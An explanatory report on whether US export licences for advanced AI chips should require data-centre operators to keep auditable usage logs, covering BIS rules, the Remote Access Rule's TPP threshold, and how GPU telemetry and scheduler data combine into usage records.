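# Telemetry and Auditable Usage Logs as a Condition of AI Chip Export Licences

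## Export licences, AI data centres and the records at issue

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues licences for advanced AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and can attach conditions to them. One possible condition is a duty to record how the chips are used and let regulators audit the records. The chips are installed in data centres, whose operators often rent out access to the chips over a network. The user of an exported chip may therefore be in another country and not own the chip, and will not appear in the shipping papers.

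### What a licence permits, and for how long

Under BIS's *Part 750*, the EAR's rules on licence applications, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described in the application and any letters of explanation. A condition can narrow it further. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review an application and recommend approval with conditions, which BIS may negotiate with the applicant before it decides. BIS also runs pre-licence checks on the recipient's identity and reliability. If the buyer or its government makes a check impossible, BIS takes that into account. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

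BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) define a licence condition as a requirement on the parties named on the licence. Anyone who breaks one violates the EAR and risks administrative or criminal penalties. BIS may also add a "rider", which only clarifies. Many limits apply without a condition. For example, a licence does not cover resale unless the applicant asked for it. But BIS would have to write a duty to keep usage logs as a condition, because it requires a positive act that nobody could infer from the licence's scope. The exporter would then have to tell the foreign buyer about it.

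The EAR also regulate what happens to a chip after delivery. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a transfer can take place without the chip moving. The Remote Access Rule, a BIS interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, builds on this idea. It concerns access by restricted-country companies, which are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under US arms embargo, including China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if a data centre later starts using them to give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. BIS's earlier *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relies on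 the company receiving the chips to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Export licences do not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have never left the country.

### From chipmaker to tenant

The H100, for example, is a widely used AI chip that NVIDIA designs and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates. A server maker mounts the chips in servers, typically eight to a machine, and sells the servers directly or through a reseller. The buyer, called the operator, runs the data centre. The operator's customers, called tenants, log in from anywhere and pay for time on the machines.

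Export law calls whoever sends the goods out the exporter, the party abroad who finally receives them the ultimate consignee, and the party who uses them the end user. In a simple sale the operator is both ultimate consignee and end user, but few AI data centres are that simple. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a since-rescinded rule in which BIS recognised that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, secure the software and use the computing power.

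The chain can also continue past the tenant. A cloud company may rent a block of servers and sublet them, or a tenant with no ties to a restricted country may train a model for a company that has such ties. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS intends the Remote Access Rule to cover the second case. In both cases, the name on the account is accurate but doesn't identify the party who benefits.

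The chipmaker knows which chips it sold and to whom. The operator knows which machines each account rented and how much it paid. Often only the tenant knows what the job was. A tenant who signs up two years after the sale will ordinarily not be named on the licence, so a logging duty has to fall mainly on the operator, even though the operator would be reporting on the tenants who provide its income. The operator can pass parts of the duty on to tenants by contract.

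### What a cluster of AI chips does

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits AI models, which consist largely of big grids of numbers. Running a model mostly means multiplying these grids together and adding up the results. The H100 has 528 units for this work, called Tensor Cores (NVIDIA, 2022).

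The largest models don't fit into one chip's memory, and the largest jobs would take one chip too long, so operators join GPUs into a cluster. Software splits the job, each chip computes its share, the chips exchange their partial results, and the next step begins. The exchange has to be fast. Each H100 can exchange data with neighbouring GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second over NVIDIA's own links, counting both directions, and other networks connect the servers.

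The two kinds of workload (computing job or service) that matter most to regulators are *training* and *inference*. Training makes a model by running a cluster through a very large set of examples and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference uses an existing model, for example to answer a question or write code. In a 2023 datasheet, NVIDIA projected that training one very large model on a cluster of H100s would take 20 hours, while a large chatbot would respond in one to two seconds. A busy chatbot can still occupy a whole cluster, because so many people query it at once.

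The same H100 can do both, so a regulator who knows that an operator owns a thousand of them still can't tell which the operator is doing. One H100 can also serve several users, since an operator can partition it into as many as seven separate instances and rent them to different tenants.

### Where, who, how much and for what

Regulators who worry about exported chips tend to have several questions, and answering them takes different kinds of evidence. *Telemetry* means the measurements that chips and servers emit while running, such as power draw, the activity of the computing units and network traffic. A *usage record* is an entry showing which tenant used which chips, when and how heavily. Operators build it from telemetry and scheduling or billing data.

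| Question | Main evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Location verification, by a technical check or an inspection | Who logs in, and what they run |
| Who uses them? | Customer checks on a tenant's identity, headquarters and owners | How much the tenant uses, and whether it works for somebody else |
| How much? | Usage records | What the computation was for |
| For what? | Workload telemetry | Whose workload it was |

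Confirming a server's location does not establish who is using it. Trading Center, an Italian site for investors, reported that NVIDIA would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of its products. The site illustrated the problem with a hypothetical server that an operator rents to an authorised customer and later makes available to a different one without moving it. The location check can return the same result as before, but the new customer has to be checked from scratch.

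Suppose an operator has a hall of 95 servers with eight H100s each and rents all of it to a permitted tenant until the end of February. On 1 March it hands the hall to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. Location checks on 28 February and 2 March will give the same result. The file on the first tenant will still be correct but no longer relevant. If the operator keeps the usage record honestly, it will show a new account name from 1 March. Telemetry might hardly change, because two companies training models of similar size on the same machines would probably draw similar amounts of power and send similar traffic between servers.

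If the first tenant stays but switches from inference to training, the location, the customer and perhaps even the number of chip-hours remain the same. Only the workload telemetry might reveal the change, and somebody would still have to interpret it, because the measurements don't directly identify the workload as training.

Usage logging can't replace location verification either. If someone unplugs a server and smuggles it across a border, its log entries stop, much as they would if it had broken down. A regulator would have reason to ask where the machine went, but couldn't tell from the logs.

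The second question, access, became pressing because companies in restricted countries that could not buy advanced chips were able to use them remotely by renting capacity in third countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. In those cases the chips could still be at the location listed in the paperwork.

### Counting computing power: TPP

"How much" needs a unit. BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review (2026) gives the definition as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula doubles it. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. With the rate counted in trillions of operations per second, the formula comes down to

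TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

NVIDIA's specification page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the standard server version of the H100, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in the 2023 datasheet, the listed rates assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity here means a regular pattern of zeros in a model's numbers, which the chip can exploit to go twice as fast. The rate without that shortcut, called the *dense* rate, is 1,979 trillion. National Law Review's figure of 15,832 for the H100 matches the dense rate multiplied by 8 bits. The headline rate would give 31,664.

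The 16-bit figures give the same result. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations with sparsity, or about 989.5 trillion without, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. The results agree because the formula multiplies by bit length. Otherwise, a chip would seem to double in power whenever its user switched to numbers half as long.

For a group of chips, one adds up the TPP of each. The sum is the *aggregate TPP*, and the amount that matters under the Remote Access Rule is 12,000,000. Dividing by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a group past the line. Servers come in eights, which makes the practical boundary a little coarser:

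- 94 servers hold 752 chips, or 11,905,664 TPP.
- 95 servers hold 760 chips, or 12,032,320 TPP.

The hall in the example above exceeds the threshold by one server. Reaching the threshold takes far fewer of the newer chips. National Law Review estimates 334 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, or five racks of 72 chips each. These are the article's own rough conversions, as BIS has published none.

TPP measures a chip's peak performance, so an H100 counts for 15,832 whether it sits idle all month or runs at full load. A tenant with 700 H100s for a year stays below 12,000,000 TPP, yet has about 320 times as many chip-days available as a tenant who exceeds that figure with 800 H100s for one day. Measuring the computation either tenant performed requires a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which depends on how long the chips ran and how busy they were. Aggregate TPP can be calculated from a list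 of installed hardware. Usage records are needed to establish how much of it a given tenant could reach on a given day, and measurements from the running machines are needed to estimate FLOP.

### What a regulator would need from the log

The operator owns the machines that produce the measurements and usually the computers that store them. It may lose a customer or its licence if the records are unfavourable. An outsider can therefore rely on a log only if it has certain properties, and it may have one of them without the others.

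A log is *tamper-evident* if an inspector can detect any later change to it. A log or measuring device is *tamper-resistant* if it is hard to alter or deceive. A log is *complete* if it includes every relevant chip and workload.

If the operator with 95 servers connects only 80 of them to a logging system that reveals any change to its entries, every entry will be genuine and the log will pass any test for alteration. But the total will be 10,132,480 TPP, well below the line, because 15 servers are missing from the log. A faulty or doctored power meter causes a different problem, since the system will preserve false readings just as it preserves true ones.

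The case for requiring usage logs in export licences therefore depends on three questions. What can a regulator learn from the logs about who used the chips, how much and for what? Can the regulator trust the logs when the company being monitored controls the machines? How much of the logs may the operator disclose to a foreign government, given its tenants' privacy, their trade secrets and the sovereignty of the country where the data centre is located?

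## What US export rules require to be recorded and reported

US export rules require companies to keep and report a lot of information about AI chips, nearly all of it about shipments and customers. BIS's published explanations of its rules and the law firms' commentaries on them describe no current general duty to log individual workloads and give the logs to a regulator. The closest requirement was in a 2024 programme that asked data centres for a logging and monitoring plan. BIS abolished the programme in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access.

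### The general duty to keep records

Under the basic record-keeping rule, Part 762 of the EAR, companies must keep the documents that relate to a controlled transaction, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years and produce them if BIS asks. The five years run from the latest of several events, including the export itself and any later re-export or diversion that the company knows of. Part 762 doesn't require anyone to measure what a chip did after delivery.

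BIS also requires regular reports for some goods. Part 743 of its rules contains these special duties. The table shows three of them, as they stood in March 2026, to illustrate what the agency usually asks for.

| Duty | Who reports, and when | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| § 743.1, certain sensitive dual-use goods | Exporter, twice a year | Control classification, number of units, destination country |
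| § 743.2, high-performance computers for certain countries | Exporter, by the end of the month after export | Licence number, end user's name and address, carrier, model and serial numbers, performance rating |
| § 743.9, advanced chips for certain chip designers | Chip fabricator, every quarter | Designer's name and address, customer-vetting form, product names, quantities sold |

An inspector could use the computer report to visit the end user's address and compare serial numbers, but not to find out who had been logging in. The exporter signs a statement that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge, but an exporter often knows little about a machine once the buyer has it.

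BIS can require more through a licence condition than through any of these reports, because it writes the condition for a particular transaction and can impose duties that last as long as the buyer holds the chips. Most of the published rules instead set out when a company needs a licence or what it must do to avoid needing one.

### The 2024 data-centre programme and the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the Validated End User (VEU) programme to data centres in specified countries, so that trusted operators could get AI chips and other controlled equipment quickly and reliably. Under the programme, the US government vets a foreign company in advance, and suppliers can then ship approved goods to it without applying for a licence each time.

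To get Data Center VEU status, an applicant had to present a logging and monitoring plan. Approved operators had to file reports with BIS and accept on-site reviews. These duties fell on the company running the machines, which also holds the usage data. But logging can cover different things. A log of who enters the server hall or signs in to the network helps with security but may not show how many chips a tenant used or for what purpose.

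Three months later, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes its worldwide licensing system, which sorted countries into tiers and took account of the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

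The Diffusion Rule also updated the VEU programme. An unofficial copy of the EAR from August 2026 still contained BIS's conditions for "universal" validated end users, one class of approved company. These companies had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under the authorisation, and before building or equipping data centres in countries not mentioned in their earlier notices. Some of them could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside a specified group of countries. BIS measured that share by the combined TPP of the chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

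To comply with the cap, a company would need an accurate inventory of every advanced chip in its corporate group and where each one was. It wouldn't need to know whether the chips were being used. For example, a group whose only advanced chips were 100,000 H100s could place up to 25,000 outside the specified countries, and that limit would be the same if half of them sat idle.

None of this governs exports today. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations until the Remote Access Rule removed it on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the Remote Access Rule also removed the Data Center VEU authorisation, the control on model weights and two licence exceptions. The export rules therefore lost their main published logging requirement for data centres just as BIS began to regulate what data centres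 rent out.

### H200-class chips for China

In January 2026 BIS changed how it reviews applications to export certain chips to China, including NVIDIA's H200. The rule, which is in force, limits the volume a supplier may send to China to half of what it sends to US customers, and requires third-party testing.

The recipient must also have procedures for screening its own customers, to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS receives the supplier's account of those procedures when it decides on the licence. Once the chips are running, BIS depends on a company in China to apply them. BIS could ask for a log of tenants in the licence as one way to check whether the company does, but the published policy is about customer screening.

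### When the Remote Access Rule requires a licence

The Remote Access Rule is the most important rule in force because it covers chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over a network. Its main provision is the new § 744.24 of the EAR. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a restricted-country company direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or 758 H100s.

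"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The control also applies to foreign-made equipment that contains covered US items, however small their share.

BIS applies the threshold to a customer's total computing power across "linked data centers", which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. If a company rents 300 H100s at each of three sites, each site provides 4,749,600 TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14,248,800 TPP and the supplier needs a licence. A record that lists the three rentals separately would not show that a licence is needed unless it also showed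 how the sites work together.

It is less clear how to count several restricted-country companies at one site. Katten and National Law Review describe access for "a" company, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access by "companies" within the rule's scope. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would be under the threshold if counted separately, as the first wording suggests, but over it if counted together. A cautious operator would record a total for each restricted-country company and a combined total for all of them at the site.

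The licence requirement can apply to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware. WilmerHale notes that this includes operators who had no part in importing the chips, and that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence for specified goods or destinations.

An older provision, § 744.23, still applies alongside the new one. BIS holds that a supplier already needed a licence to export advanced chips on behalf of a restricted-country company. According to WilmerHale, this covers cases where such a company buys the chips or is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the total compute.

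The two tests catch different customers:

- A restricted-country company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre has 60% of the capacity but only 9,499,200 TPP. It meets the older test and stays below the new threshold.
- A company that rents 800 of the 10,000 H100s in a large one has 8% of the capacity and 12,665,600 TPP. It passes the new threshold and comes nowhere near the older one.

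To apply the older test, an operator needs to know the data centre's total compute and the customer's share of it. The result could also depend on whether "total compute" means the chips available or the computing done. A tenant with 40% of the chips could do most of the computing in a month when the other tenants' machines were idle. WilmerHale writes of the data centre's "computing capacity", which suggests counting the chips available to each tenant.

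### Customer checks and the records they leave

A chip supplier can't see who rents time in a foreign data centre, so the rule makes the supplier ask the data centre. National Law Review reports that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships. If the supplier doesn't resolve it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation.

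The operator therefore collects information about its tenants, and the supplier keeps a file on the operator's checks. BIS doesn't routinely receive that file but can request it under the general record-keeping rules, perhaps years later, when the tenants have changed.

The ownership checks also cover more than the licence requirement does. Under BIS's text, whether a licence is needed depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a firm and its ultimate parent are both headquartered in Singapore and a Chinese investor holds 30% of the firm's shares, the checks should pick up that stake, but the stake alone would not make the firm subject to the licence requirement. Jones Day summarises the requirement more broadly and includes entities that people in restricted countries own or control. BIS's own wording is the safer guide, though an operator with such a tenant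 would want legal advice.

The relevant company may not even be the operator's customer, because the rule also covers permitted tenants that train or provide models for restricted-country companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that suppliers and operators may need to know more about their customers' customers and how the capacity is used, and warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Usage records could therefore become a condition of sale even if no rule requires them. A chip supplier worried about its own liability could refuse to sell unless the operator promised to keep such records, and the operator could put the same promise into its contracts with tenants.

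### Chips that are already abroad

Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must give each recipient a notice, because a data centre with no restricted-country customers when the chips arrive may gain one later. According to Jones Day, the notice must say that using the chips to provide computing power above the threshold to restricted-country companies will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers them for that purpose must obtain it. National Law Review adds that the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

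The notice makes it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know, but the operator still has to detect when a customer crosses the threshold. In practice it would need an up-to-date list of which chips each tenant can use, who owns the tenant, and the TPP of each allocation. Many operators presumably have most of this already because they need it for billing.

Operators that were already serving restricted-country companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may face export restrictions in future. BIS will decide applications under § 744.24 case by case. These licences may be the most natural place for a usage-logging condition, because the operator would be asking to rent large amounts of computing power to a company that the US government is worried about, and BIS could ask for records in exchange.

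The transition is partly unclear. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not said which existing prohibition these licences would lift, or defined "significant" for operators in this position, although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is also unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The rule already binds companies, although BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

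### Recommender systems and monthly reports

Two exclusions allow companies to do without a licence if somebody reports to BIS instead.

One concerns commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. According to WilmerHale, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ordering, filtering or recommending what a business offers its users, such as goods or videos. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

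A Chinese online retailer that rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand to rank products for its shoppers could qualify for the exclusion. It would no longer qualify if it also used the same chips, under the same contract, to write product descriptions with a language model. The exclusion depends entirely on what the chips are running, but the only evidence it requires, according to published accounts, is a report from the exporter, who is unlikely to know. A later section considers whether telemetry could confirm such a report.

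The other exclusion applies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS believes that chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users, so it now requires a licence to send advanced chips there, whatever their use. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports under a new § 743.10.

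WilmerHale says that these reports contain detailed product information. They therefore resemble the older reports on high-performance computers, and they should help BIS track which American companies have received which chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise says that the reporting duty falls on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, whereas Katten's summary says it falls on the recipient. The difference affects what BIS could learn, because a supplier can report on deliveries, but a recipient could in principle report on tenants as well. BIS has some room to adjust the process, since it has put the filing instructions for the exclusions on its website and warns that they may change.

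Section 744.24 still applies despite the exemption from the destination licence. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips under the monthly reporting arrangement but still needs a licence if it rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company.

### Customer records or workload telemetry?

The duties in force produce fairly detailed records of who bought the chips and records of varying quality on who rents them. The published accounts describe no requirement to record how busy each chip was, how long a job ran, how much data moved between servers or whether a job was training or inference.

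This is partly because the threshold is set in aggregate TPP, which an operator can work out for each tenant from a rental agreement and a list of hardware. A limit on FLOP would have required the operator to take measurements.

Even so, several of the rule's legal tests depend on facts that a customer file can't establish, such as whether a recommender system does nothing but recommend, whether separate sites share workloads and whether a permitted tenant is training a model for somebody else. For these facts, the present system relies on declarations, contracts and the diligence of companies that would lose business if they found a problem. Telemetry might not do better, particularly in the last case, where the measurements might look the same whoever receives the finished model. But a licence condition could require evidence on these points that the general rules don't.

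### Unpublished licences and the Gulf states

Some operators may have agreed to more than the published rules require. US law treats licence applications and the terms of individual licences as confidential, so outsiders usually learn of a condition only if the government or a company chooses to reveal it.

In the best-known examples, the Commerce Department announced in November 2025 that it had authorised chip exports to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, one in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, provided that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement didn't set out what the companies had to report. They might have to submit an inventory and a list of customers, or something much closer to usage logs. The licences may therefore require workload monitoring, but the announcement isn't enough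 evidence to cite them as a precedent for it.

In July 2026 BIS announced that it would significantly upgrade the UAE's export-control status. But Holland & Knight lists a UAE licence requirement among the new measures in the Remote Access Rule, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. As under the old VEU programme, the US government can set reporting terms when it approves those entities, without requiring a licence for every shipment.

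### The Chip Security Act and Malaysia's disclosure plan

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add to these records. It would require advanced chips to have a means of location verification before export. A licence holder would have to tell BIS promptly if it had credible information that a chip was not at the location on the licence, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department could also keep a register of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current end user.

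The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, and lawmakers have also considered it in connection with the annual defence authorisation bill. Until Congress enacts it, companies have no duty to comply.

A register of current end users would improve on shipping papers, which name the end user at the time of sale. Its usefulness for rented computing would depend on whom it counts as the end user. If it names the operator, it will contain no information about tenants. Either way, the bill as introduced is mainly about finding missing chips and would not require anyone to record workloads.

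Malaysia may go further in one respect. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This is still a plan, and the duty would be separate from any US licence. Power use is at least a measurement of running machines. A data centre that reports importing 5,000 GPUs but draws enough electricity for 10,000 would have a discrepancy to explain. But the figure for a whole site won't show which tenant used the power, and it also includes air conditioning and ordinary servers.

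### Can BIS regulate remote computing without a new law?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its power over exports. BIS can clearly regulate the shipment of a chip, but lawyers disagree about whether it can also regulate a foreign company that already has the chip and rents out its computing power.

BIS's earlier advice makes its present position harder to defend. WilmerHale quotes the agency as saying that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies widely relied on this guidance. BIS also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 act to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute. The bill has had some bipartisan support but had not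 become law as of mid-November 2026.

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones. It argues that the rule regulates what happens to the chips. Since the EAR count a change of end use as a transfer, BIS can require a licence when an operator starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose.

BIS now also argues that an October 2023 rule already prohibited some remote access to advanced chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that the rule barred the export of such chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but did not expressly mention rented computing power. Chinese companies went on renting the chips in Southeast Asia, apparently lawfully. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that the licence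 requirement applies to these companies worldwide. According to WilmerHale, BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to disclose this voluntarily. The National Law Review article is openly sceptical of BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. WilmerHale describes that reading more narrowly, though, as applying where the restricted-country company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's compute, which is where it is easiest to say that the exporter supplied the chips "for" that company.

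BIS has its strongest legal case for the rule when a supplier ships new chips and knows what the data centre will do with them, because there is an export to regulate. Its case is probably weakest against an operator that bought its chips years ago without special conditions and has just signed a Chinese tenant. BIS then has to rely on its definition of a transfer, and the operator can point to the old cloud guidance.

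A usage-logging condition in a new licence would largely avoid this dispute, because the buyer would accept the duty to get the chips and BIS would be using its long-standing power to set export terms. Imposing the same duty on everyone who already has advanced chips would be much harder, and Congress may have to pass something like the Remote Access Security Act before BIS could do so with confidence.

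## How telemetry becomes a usage record

An operator that accepted a logging condition would already have most of the data it needs, but in separate systems. A chip's readings are labelled with its serial number rather than the tenant's name, so someone has to join them to the scheduling and billing data.

### One job, from submission to record

Suppose a tenant wants to train a model on 256 H100s, which fill 32 servers. It submits the job to a *scheduler*, the program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. The request includes the tenant's account, the number of chips, a time limit and the program to run. The tenant usually names the job too, and can choose any name.

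When 32 servers are free, the scheduler starts the job and records its number, the servers assigned to it and the start time. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research and AI clusters, keeps these entries in an accounting database and adds the end time when the job ends. Many other clusters run on Kubernetes, which manages software packaged in containers. On those clusters, the equivalent entry links a container to the chips it may use.

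While the job runs, counters inside each chip add up events such as the cycles in which its matrix units are busy. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the readings pass through the driver to NVML, a library that gives other programs access to basic readings, and then to DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), which gathers more detailed readings from all the GPUs in a server. An *agent*, a small background program on each server, collects the results and can send them elsewhere.

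Finally, a database matches each reading to a job by the chip's serial number and the time, and each job to an account.

| Step | Data | Who controls it | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant submits the job | Account, chips wanted, time limit, job name | Tenant writes it, operator stores it | Once per job |
| Scheduler assigns chips | Job number, servers, start and end times | Operator | At each start and stop |
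| Counters run | Activity, traffic, power, temperature, errors | Whoever administers the server, through the chipmaker's driver | Continuous; DCGM reads activity counters once a second by default |
| Agent collects readings | Readings with a time and a chip's identity | Whoever administers the server | 30 seconds to a minute |
| Database joins readings to the account | Usage record | Operator | At the end of the job or billing period |

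NVIDIA designs the counters and the driver, but everything in the table runs on machines that the operator or its tenant administers.

### What the signals measure

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Compute-unit activity | Share of time in which the chip's processing blocks have work in progress, averaged over all the blocks |
| Matrix-unit activity | Share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are busy |
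| Memory traffic | Share of cycles in which data moves to or from the chip's own memory |
| Chip-to-chip traffic | Bytes exchanged with other GPUs and with the rest of the server |
| Network traffic | Bytes exchanged between servers, counted at network cards and switches |
| Power | Watts drawn by a chip, a server or a rack |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip and its memory |
| Errors | Fault codes, memory errors and failing links |
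| Device identity | Serial number, model, driver and firmware versions |

Operators collect most of these signals to keep the machines running. For instance, a hot chip slows itself down, and repeated memory errors often mean a part is about to fail. Some signals are hard to divide between customers. If seven tenants share one H100, the power reading covers the whole chip, so the operator has to estimate each tenant's share.

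Dashboards tend to show "GPU utilisation" first. NVIDIA's manual for NVML defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product. The figure is easy to misread because it does not measure how much of the chip the kernel occupies or show what it calculates.

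An H100 has 132 processing blocks, each with four matrix units called Tensor Cores. If a kernel keeps one block constantly busy and leaves the other 131 idle, GPU utilisation is 100%, but compute-unit activity is only 1/132, or about 0.8%. If the kernel only copies data, matrix-unit activity is zero. In large training jobs, chips also spend part of their time waiting for each other's partial results. The kernel that handles the exchange counts as running, so utilisation stays high while the chip does little arithmetic.

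Matrix-unit activity is a much better guide, since AI models consist mostly of matrix multiplication. It still isn't a count of operations, because the work done in a busy cycle depends on the bit length of the numbers, among other things.

Other chipmakers offer broadly similar readings. AMD's management software reports engine activity, memory activity, power, temperature and link traffic for its Instinct GPUs, and its metrics exporter can label the readings with a Slurm job or a Kubernetes container. AMD's headline activity figure also measures busy time. Google's monitoring for its AI chips, called TPUs, includes a figure that comes closer to measuring arithmetic. It divides the operations that the chip's main computing block performed over the past minute by the most it could have performed. A licence condition that asked only for "utilisation" would therefore produce different quantities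 from different chips.

### A sample record

For the job on 256 H100s, the finished record might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 88213, "ranker-v2" | Scheduler; the tenant chose the name |
| Account | T-0417 | Billing system |
| Chips | 256 H100s, with a list of serial numbers | Scheduler and device identity |
| Start and end | 2 December 2026, 08:00 to 14:30 UTC | Scheduler |
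| Chip-hours | 1,664 | 256 × 6.5 hours |
| Aggregate TPP | 4,052,992 | 256 × 15,832 |
| GPU utilisation, average | 98% | NVML |
| Matrix-unit activity, average | 41% | DCGM |
| Power, average per chip | 610 watts | NVML |
| Energy used by the chips | 1,015 kilowatt-hours | 1,664 × 0.61 |
| Readings per signal | 99,712 of 99,840 expected | Agent |

The last row is worth keeping because the averages alone would not show that readings are missing. One reading a minute from 256 chips over 390 minutes should give 99,840 readings. Here the agent on one server stopped for 16 minutes, so the record lacks 128 readings from that server's eight chips.

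The record doesn't identify the company behind account T-0417, which should be named in the customer file. The job's name suggests a recommender system, but the tenant could give the same name to a language model. An auditor would have to compare the name with the measurements, and even then might not be able to tell which it was.

A record like this fits on one page, but the readings behind it take up far more space. A thousand chips with 20 signals each, read once a second, produce 1,000 × 20 × 86,400 = 1.728 billion readings a day. At 16 bytes per reading, half for the time and half for the value, that is about 28 gigabytes a day before compression, or about 50 terabytes over five years, the usual period for keeping export records. That is a modest amount of storage for a company that owns a thousand H100s, so cost alone is a weak reason not to keep the data.

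Reading the signals once a minute cuts the volume to 28.8 million readings a day. This is enough to calculate chip-hours and average power, but it loses the rise and fall within each minute, which can help distinguish different kinds of workload.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service collects such readings from many sites. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It is free for owners and operators of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and for cloud tenants, but they must first apply and get NVIDIA's approval (NVIDIA, *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*).

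The customer installs an agent on each server, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Customers can check what the agent collects by reading its open-source code or writing sample output to a local file. NVIDIA says the agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings, and that it collects only data about the machine and its state. The cloud service displays inventory, utilisation, power, temperature and faults for the whole fleet.

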